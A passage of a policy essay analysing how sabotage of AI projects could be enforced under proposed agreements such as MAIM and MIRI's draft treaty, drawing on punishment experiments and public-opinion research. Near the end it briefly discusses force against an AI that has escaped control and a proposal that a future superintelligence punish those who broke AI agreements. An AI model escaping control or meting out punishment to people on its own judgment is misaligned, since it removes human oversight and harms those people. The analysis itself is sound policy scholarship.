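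Later work suggests that consent matters more than having a single punisher. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to somebody else. Groups could sustain cooperation when members gave up this power voluntarily, but not when everyone punished separately. By contrast, in the game in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, players had imperfect information about each other's conduct. Giving one player all the power to punish stopped people from punishing cooperators, but it didn't make the group cooperate more.

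Parties to arms control agreements usually have poor information. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players choose between kinds of punishment and varied how well they could see each other's contributions, and therefore any breach. How well a central punisher did depended on that visibility and on whether it kept players from punishing cooperators. The experiment did not vary how well players could see the punishment, which is what a saboteur hides.

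Outside the laboratory, several researchers, including Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, have found that Americans are more supportive of military action when the Security Council endorses it. In an experiment by Bearce and Cook (2015), news of the Council's authorization shifted opinion even among people who knew and cared little about foreign affairs. More broadly, American studies have found that arguments from international law shift opinion by about 4 to 20 percentage points.

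Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, examines how such approval might work through public opinion. In his theory, people treat the Council's vote as information about whether a policy is sound, so they learn little from a veto by a government that always objects. By that reasoning, many people in the other member states might disregard the veto by B's ally and support action against B, though they would not necessarily think of it as the council's action.

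### What voters make of a secret

Americans' dislike of covert action is clear in opinion polls but much weaker in experiments. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 adults, more people favored military action to stop an Iranian bomb than favored covert action. But Myrick points out in *Why So Secretive?* that people may have thought covert action less likely to work. She ran three survey experiments that held the circumstances and outcome of an intervention constant and varied whether the government had kept it secret. Respondents had only a weak preference for openness and cared much more about whether the operation succeeded.

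That helps a government whose role in sabotage leaks out, at least if the sabotage worked. Secrecy bothered people more when it gave their government no operational advantage. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found a similar distinction for diplomacy. People minded secrecy less when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and more when it let a government avoid criticism at home. A government that stays silent for years after its sabotage has ended would probably find it hard to justify its secrecy with the reasons people accept more readily.

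*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that statements by unnamed officials can raise support for force, because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. Much of what the public knows about Stuxnet came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, studied the public in the target country through three experiments with representative samples of Americans. In the first, 954 participants read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, along with evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the attacker admitted the attack, and others that the attacker denied it. The denial reduced participants' desire for a harsh response even though it contradicted the evidence, mostly because it made them less certain who was responsible and less worried about their country's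 reputation. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference, so the effect may depend on the scenario.

Bloch and McManus expect the uncertainty to work at least as well on third countries, whose governments may welcome a reason to stay out, but they didn't test this. Their prediction fits the other members' near silence on Stuxnet fairly well. A government in Brasília or Jakarta could read the press reports and still truthfully say that nobody had confirmed them.

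### From students to governments

Governments differ from these participants in important ways. Xiao and Houser's students were anonymous and could not hit back at whoever fined them. States know their enemies, and Syria's neighbors may have kept quiet in 2007 because they disliked Syria. Governments also have intelligence services, so they are less uncertain than the public about who did what. The survey respondents were mostly Americans, while many NPT members have governments that worry less about voters.

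The experiments are still worth considering. Bloch and McManus cite surveys in which democratic officials say that public opinion guides them, and argue that officials care about their country's reputation at least as much as voters do. Governments also behave as if collective approval mattered to them. States that want to use force often make substantial concessions to get all fifteen votes in the Security Council, even though nine are enough if no permanent member vetoes. The experiments are more useful for suggesting why members react as they do than for predicting how strongly they will react.

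The experiments on hidden punishment, with 96 and 132 participants, are also small for conclusions about whole institutions. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known punishment experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories, where the original had 84. The experiments on hidden punishment should be repeated on a similar scale.

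A larger sample wouldn't fix a gap in the designs. These experiments vary either who authorized a punishment or how much people learn about it. The historical cases have a similar gap, which is easier to see when they are sorted by both:

| | The attacker admits it | The attacker does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| **A collective body authorized it** | The 1991 war to free Kuwait | No known case |
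| **No collective body authorized it** | Osirak in 1981, Iran in 2025 and 2026 | Stuxnet, Al Kibar until 2018 |

The pairs of attacks on Iraq and Iran let us compare reactions to hidden and open operations that were not authorized. Research on the Security Council's approval compares reactions to open operations with and without authorization. Neither comparison shows how members would react to an authorized operation that nobody admits, such as one under a sealed mandate.

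We can't estimate how many people would accept an authorized but unadmitted attack by adding the two effects together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of people in the member states accept an attack that is neither authorized nor admitted. Admission alone raises this to 45 percent, and adding authorization raises it to 60. If the two effects were independent, authorization would also add 15 points to acceptance of a hidden attack, raising it to 55 percent. But people can hardly give the council credit for a decision they don't know about, so the true figure might be 40. It might also be between 40 and 55 if everyone knew in advance from the treaty that such operations were possible.

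An experimenter could test responses to hidden and open enforcement by giving people in several countries one of four accounts of the attack on State B's data center. The accounts would differ in whether the council authorized the attack and whether the attacker admits it. In the authorized but unadmitted version, readers would learn only that the treaty allows sealed mandates and that the center has gone offline. The experimenter should ask whether readers approve of the attack, as existing surveys do, and whether their own government should obey the council the next time it rules against them. The second question is more useful for assessing the regime's authority.

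## What proposed AI agreements do with sabotage

No treaty in force in late 2026 penalizes a state for how it develops AI. Companies and governments have made voluntary commitments, and the United States and China have begun talks that don't yet set rules for either government. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of guardrails that balance "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI race America can actually win* (2026).

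State B's agreement is therefore still hypothetical, but sabotage is central to two proposals from 2025. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, assumes that rival states will sabotage each other's projects without asking anyone's permission. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would let any member sabotage a violator under conditions written into the treaty.

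### Sabotage without a common rule

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state that had it alone could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, which the three think could delay a project with little harm to diplomatic relations. If that failed, the rivals could move on to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. Under this proposal, states wouldn't need a treaty, but they should make it known in advance that they are ready to act.

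MAIM thus combines a public threat with secret acts. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defends the sabotage as self-defence that keeps a balance of power. The trigger is that a rival *perceives* a project as an imminent threat. A state could therefore be sabotaged without having broken any promise. In this basic form MAIM doesn't claim to enforce a common rule, so it is hardly a criticism that it fails the four conditions for a regime's sanction.

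Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who the saboteur might be. That seems right for a government deciding whether to start a project, since it only has to believe that somebody would probably wreck it. However, they also want early, milder sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and this works only if the state recognizes the sabotage and connects it with its own conduct. A laboratory that mistakes sabotage for faulty chips will miss the warning, and one with several rivals may not know which of them to reassure.

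A line that states have drawn publicly would help the target of unacknowledged sabotage infer the reason for it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. If two powers had both warned against such research, a laboratory that ran into strange failures a week after starting it could reasonably guess the cause.

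MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that outsiders can't see when a laboratory crosses such a line. They would need inspections to find out, but under MAIM they are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, and they can't make that threat properly until they can tell when the line has been crossed. The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly. If a state is sabotaged whatever it does, the sabotage gives it no more reason to change its conduct than a batch of faulty chips would.

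Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will develop into agreements with inspections, backed by the threat of disabling projects that violate them. Sabotage would then be a response to a breach, but their essay doesn't name a body that would establish the breach or judge the saboteur afterwards.

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline suggests that he advises bombing, but the article also quotes him calling it the most dangerous option.

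In Stokes's scenario, China has broken no agreement, and the United States may be pursuing AGI too. An American attack would therefore be more like a commercial rival wrecking State B's data center than like enforcement. Stokes also thinks AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, which weakens the case for taking the risk of an attack.

### A treaty that permits sabotage

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary on each article. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

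Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A state that wanted to cheat quickly would therefore need a large data center, which is easier for a saboteur to find.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and coordinate inspections. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

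Article XII lists examples of these actions: cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware, and disabling particular facilities. Any member with credible evidence may act alone, without waiting for the Council's recommendation. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short, but they concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks is necessary for its safety.

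They also explain why they put this in writing when similar agreements often leave it implicit. They consider the threat central to whether the agreement would work and think clear incentives make it more effective. Writing it down also let them add safeguards against abuse.

It is less clear whether a Protective Action would be the collective's act. According to the draft, Article XII "authorizes" such actions, which suggests that the members grant a power they would otherwise lack. But the same article bases the actions on each state's existing right of self-defence under the UN Charter. MIRI's *Summary* describes the agreement as acknowledging a right of states in one passage and as authorizing them to act in another.

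A state that uses a power granted by the treaty can claim to act for the members, which it can't do if it relies on self-defence. The self-defence argument is also weak because, as Roscini argued about Stuxnet, the target hasn't carried out an armed attack. The drafters would do better to rely on consent, since every member has arguably agreed in advance that others may act against it under these conditions.

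Article XII also allows action against states that never joined, though, and those states haven't consented to it. A state that withdraws would be in the same position after its twelve months' notice. Either kind of state may be doing something very dangerous, but it can't breach a treaty that doesn't bind it, so an attack on it isn't the treaty's sanction.

The same goes for attacks on an AI system that has escaped everyone's control. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the law and policy blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The Latin phrase in the title means that parties must keep their agreements. A rogue AI has made no agreement, so destroying the machines it runs on would be closer to containing a hazard than to punishing an offence.

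### State B under Article XII

Suppose State B's agreement had contained Article XII from the start and everything else had happened as before. The wrecking of the data center meets some of the article's requirements and fails others:

| What Article XII asks for | The wrecking of B's data center, never admitted |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Met by the inspectors' report |
| Last resort | Doubtful, since no state is known to have tried milder measures of its own |
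| Necessity and proportion | Possibly met, but nobody can ask the saboteur for its reasons |
| Care for civilians | Possibly met |
| No aim beyond stopping the AI project | Impossible to check |
| A public statement | Failed |
| An end once the threat is over | Met by a single explosion, impossible to check for code left in B's network |
| Immunity from reprisals | Not earned, because the act lacks the statement |
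| Review by the council | Stalled until somebody shows that the act was a Protective Action |

The evidence here is better than it would often be. The draft also helps the accuser by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so B couldn't defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better translation program. But the article doesn't specify who must find the evidence credible, so the acting state judges it before anyone else does, and others may never judge it at all.

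The requirement of last resort means that, except in emergencies, milder steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first. B's council tried to restrict trade and failed. A strict reader could reply that any member could have cut its own trade with B, or stopped issuing visas to B's officials, without a vote. A saboteur that hoped to stay hidden might avoid those steps because they would make B suspect it.

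The act most clearly fails the requirement for a public statement. The acting state has to explain the protective purpose, identify what it targeted, set conditions for stopping, and promise to stop when B meets them. This statement is close to the note that State A sent B in the earlier example, except that it is public.

The statement may come "at initiation or as soon as security permits". Scher and colleagues don't limit the delay or say who decides when security permits. A state that used a secret flaw in B's software might argue that security won't permit a statement while the flaw is still useful, which could be years. The article requires a statement for each action, so a state that never makes one has not complied, but at any given time it could claim that security didn't yet permit one.

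The statement doesn't have to name the acting state, so a government might try to publish it anonymously through a lawyer or the technical body. B would learn how to make the attacks stop, which is most of what it needs. But B could put little trust in an anonymous promise to stop, and the members would have no one to question during the review.

The immunity clause gives a saboteur some reason to come forward. Members promise not to retaliate against a "measured" Protective Action or to treat one that meets the requirements as aggression. A hidden saboteur gets no such protection if B later identifies it. But ordinary attackers could also misuse the clause. The government of the commercial rival that wrecked B's data center to win a race could publish a statement about the dangers of superintelligence and claim immunity, and the review would be the only obstacle to that claim.

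### Stuxnet as a precedent

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for Article XII, along with the UN sanctions on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. But Stuxnet would not meet their requirement of a public statement, since they can write only that the United States and Israel "reportedly" collaborated on the virus.

They might answer that they cite precedents only to show that states can and do take such actions. They warn in their introduction that a precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but doesn't prove it will work. Stuxnet is then evidence that governments will sabotage a forbidden program, but not that they will announce the sabotage, set out when they will stop, or submit to review.

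The other examples provide little of that evidence either. The UN sanctions followed a collective decision, but they were not sabotage. The governments that bombed Iraq in 1998 publicly explained why, but their legal argument was disputed. Article XII therefore combines a familiar kind of operation with a procedure that states have rarely, if ever, used for such operations.

The draft would also make it harder for an accused state to trust inspectors. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. These are the two governments best placed to use the inspectors' findings in an attack. After the UNSCOM scandal in Iraq, the panel under Celso Amorim recommended that intelligence flow only to the inspectors, not from them.

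Inspectors would then have sent the layout of State B's data center to Washington and Beijing as part of their job, so B would not need to wonder whether one of them had leaked it. Scher and colleagues propose this because neither power would trust the agreement without checking the evidence itself. B would have accepted the arrangement when it joined. But after an unexplained attack, B would have a much stronger argument for shutting the inspectors out than Iran had at Karaj.

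### Review by two rivals

The draft requires the Executive Council to review every Protective Action. If the Council finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation. But all "proactive" Council decisions require consensus, and the Council begins with two members.

Scher and colleagues don't say whether a finding against a saboteur counts as proactive. If it does, the review works best when neither the United States nor China is involved. When one small member sabotages another, for example, both powers may be willing to judge the case on its merits. But if the United States sabotages a small member, it can block any finding against itself, and China can only object. The sabotage then stands, because the draft attaches consequences only to an adverse finding. Pellet saw the same danger in the Security Council's veto.

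A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. In a council of two, requiring both votes for a finding lets each member block a finding against itself, while requiring only one lets each member condemn the other. Excluding the accused member from the vote has the same effect as requiring only one vote, because its main rival would be the only judge left.

The problem is worst when one power sabotages the other. Suppose the United States secretly ruins a Chinese training run that broke the ban. Each country can block a finding against itself, so neither China's violation nor the American response would be judged. Yet these are the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, and they are among the most capable saboteurs.

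The veto could also prolong a Protective Action. An action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, but each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the saboteur is a Council member, it might veto the certificate that would oblige it to stop. B could switch off every chip, let the inspectors in and satisfy them completely, and still not get the certificate. The draft offers other ways for an action to end, such as B's verified surrender of its chips, but that is a much greater concession than obeying the cap.

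Scher and colleagues designed the Council to reflect who holds power, and they are probably right that neither country would join an agreement that the other could turn against it. The Council may invite other members to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but those members can't vote. Another version of the clause, published as *Article XII* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires the Council to report each review to a conference of all the parties. Reporting wouldn't break a deadlock, but the other members would learn of it and could ask why it happened.

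### Ways to make a saboteur answerable

The simplest way for drafters to tighten these rules is to require a mandate before anyone acts. The Council can already recommend Protective Actions after finding a violation, so drafters could require that recommendation before any state acts. Sabotage under such a mandate would clearly be the collective's act.

The drawback, as with a sealed mandate, is that B's ally could block the sabotage or warn B. A government convinced that the training run might kill everyone would probably ignore the requirement.

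An emergency provision in the draft might soften this. It lets the Director-General change the limits on training at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A treaty could let the same official permit sabotage on those terms. A veto would then end an operation after a month but couldn't prevent it. This would suit only reversible damage, since ending the permission wouldn't restore a burned data center. It would also give an extraordinary power to one person, whom the United States and China appoint and can recall.

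Sealed notice would preserve more secrecy. Before acting, the saboteur would deposit a dated document identifying itself, the breach, the target and the conditions for ending the sabotage. If B complained, a reviewer could open the document and compare it with what had happened. The reviewer could also tell B that a notice existed and pass on its conditions without naming the sender. If there was no notice, B would know it faced an accident or an unauthorized attack.

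The technical body should not hold such a notice. Article X would require it to forward the notice to both powers, so Beijing would receive an American notice about an operation in China. If the drafters made an exception, the inspectors would be keeping secrets about attacks on the sites they visit, and the targeted state would be right to distrust them. A separate registrar with no inspectors would be safer, but a single leak could still ruin the operation, and a state that expected never to be caught would have little reason to file anything.

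Sealed notice also doesn't make the sabotage collective, because a state can tell a registrar about an act the other members would never have approved. The treaty would have to authorize this type of action in advance, in enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether it covered the reported act.

The drafters could also replace "as soon as security permits" with a deadline of, say, thirty days after the operation begins. The saboteur would keep the advantage of surprise, and B would eventually get an explanation and know whom to complain about. If the deadline passed without a statement, every member could treat the act as an ordinary attack.

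Whether a saboteur would meet the deadline depends partly on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation by B would do the saboteur 10 units of harm. If the saboteur admits the act, there is a 20 percent chance that B will retaliate despite the promise of immunity, so the expected harm is 2. If it stays silent, and there is a 50 percent chance that B will identify it and retaliate, the expected harm is 5, so it does better to admit the act. But if that chance is only 10 percent, the expected harm from silence is 1, and it does better to stay silent.

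In general, a state does better to admit sabotage when exposure is more likely than the target breaking its promise. That isn't very encouraging, since the target has by assumption just broken the agreement. Admission may also reveal how the saboteur got in, which makes it less attractive. But officials talk and code spreads, so the chance of exposure over ten years is higher than it first appears.

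The deadline also has a drawback for State B. If the damage comes from code that keeps disrupting the training run, State B could spend a month changing the wrong things, as it did when State A sent no note.

### A switch agreed in advance

States might also avoid sabotage by agreeing beforehand on a way to turn the machines off. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches in passing. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. They would also require an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to approve in writing any training run above the lower threshold before it starts.

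If chips ran large jobs only with a licence that several keyholders had to renew every month, the keyholders could respond to a council finding that B had broken the cap by not renewing B's licence. B's run would then stop, with no physical damage. B would know who stopped it, why, and what it had to do to get the licence back. This could meet all four conditions for a sanction, and it is closer to the IAEA's power to suspend technical help than to Stuxnet.

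The keyholders could still misuse the switch, and how easily depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If there are five keyholders and a renewal needs all five, one enemy of B can shut down its data centers out of spite. If it needs only one, B's ally alone can keep the forbidden run going. If it needs three, neither can decide alone, and stopping the run takes three refusals. In general, when a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

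With two keyholders there is no such middle setting, because either each can stop the other's machines alone or both must agree to stop them. Scher and colleagues chose the stricter setting for approvals, so the United States or China could refuse any monitored run anywhere, including on the other's territory. Two governments that feared superintelligence more than they feared each other might accept this, but either might be tempted to use its veto as leverage in an ordinary trade dispute.

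A switch also works only on chips that have one. It might have stopped State B, whose undeclared run took place in a data center that the inspectors could visit, but it would not stop a run at a hidden site full of older chips. Scher and colleagues consider remote technical controls immature and expect cheats to get around them if inspectors don't know where the chips are. Owners could, for instance, decline to install the necessary software. Even a reliable switch would carry a risk, because a hacker who stole enough keys could disable hospitals and banks that used the same data centers. For hidden sites, the members would still have to rely on inspection, sanctions and perhaps sabotage.

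*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a penalty that no government would have to carry out. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. A later superintelligence would know they had agreed to this, perhaps from its training data. If it was friendly and cooperative, it could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Manheim doesn't discuss sabotage and claims only that the idea would shift incentives at least marginally.

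Unlike MAIM in its basic form, the proposal openly states the rule and the penalty before anyone breaks the rule. But nobody could review what a superintelligence decided to do to the offenders, and it could act only after the forbidden project had succeeded. Manheim argues that building a system too badly aligned to care about the agreement would be foolish for its makers as well. But the members of B's agreement adopted their cap because they feared that somebody might build one anyway.
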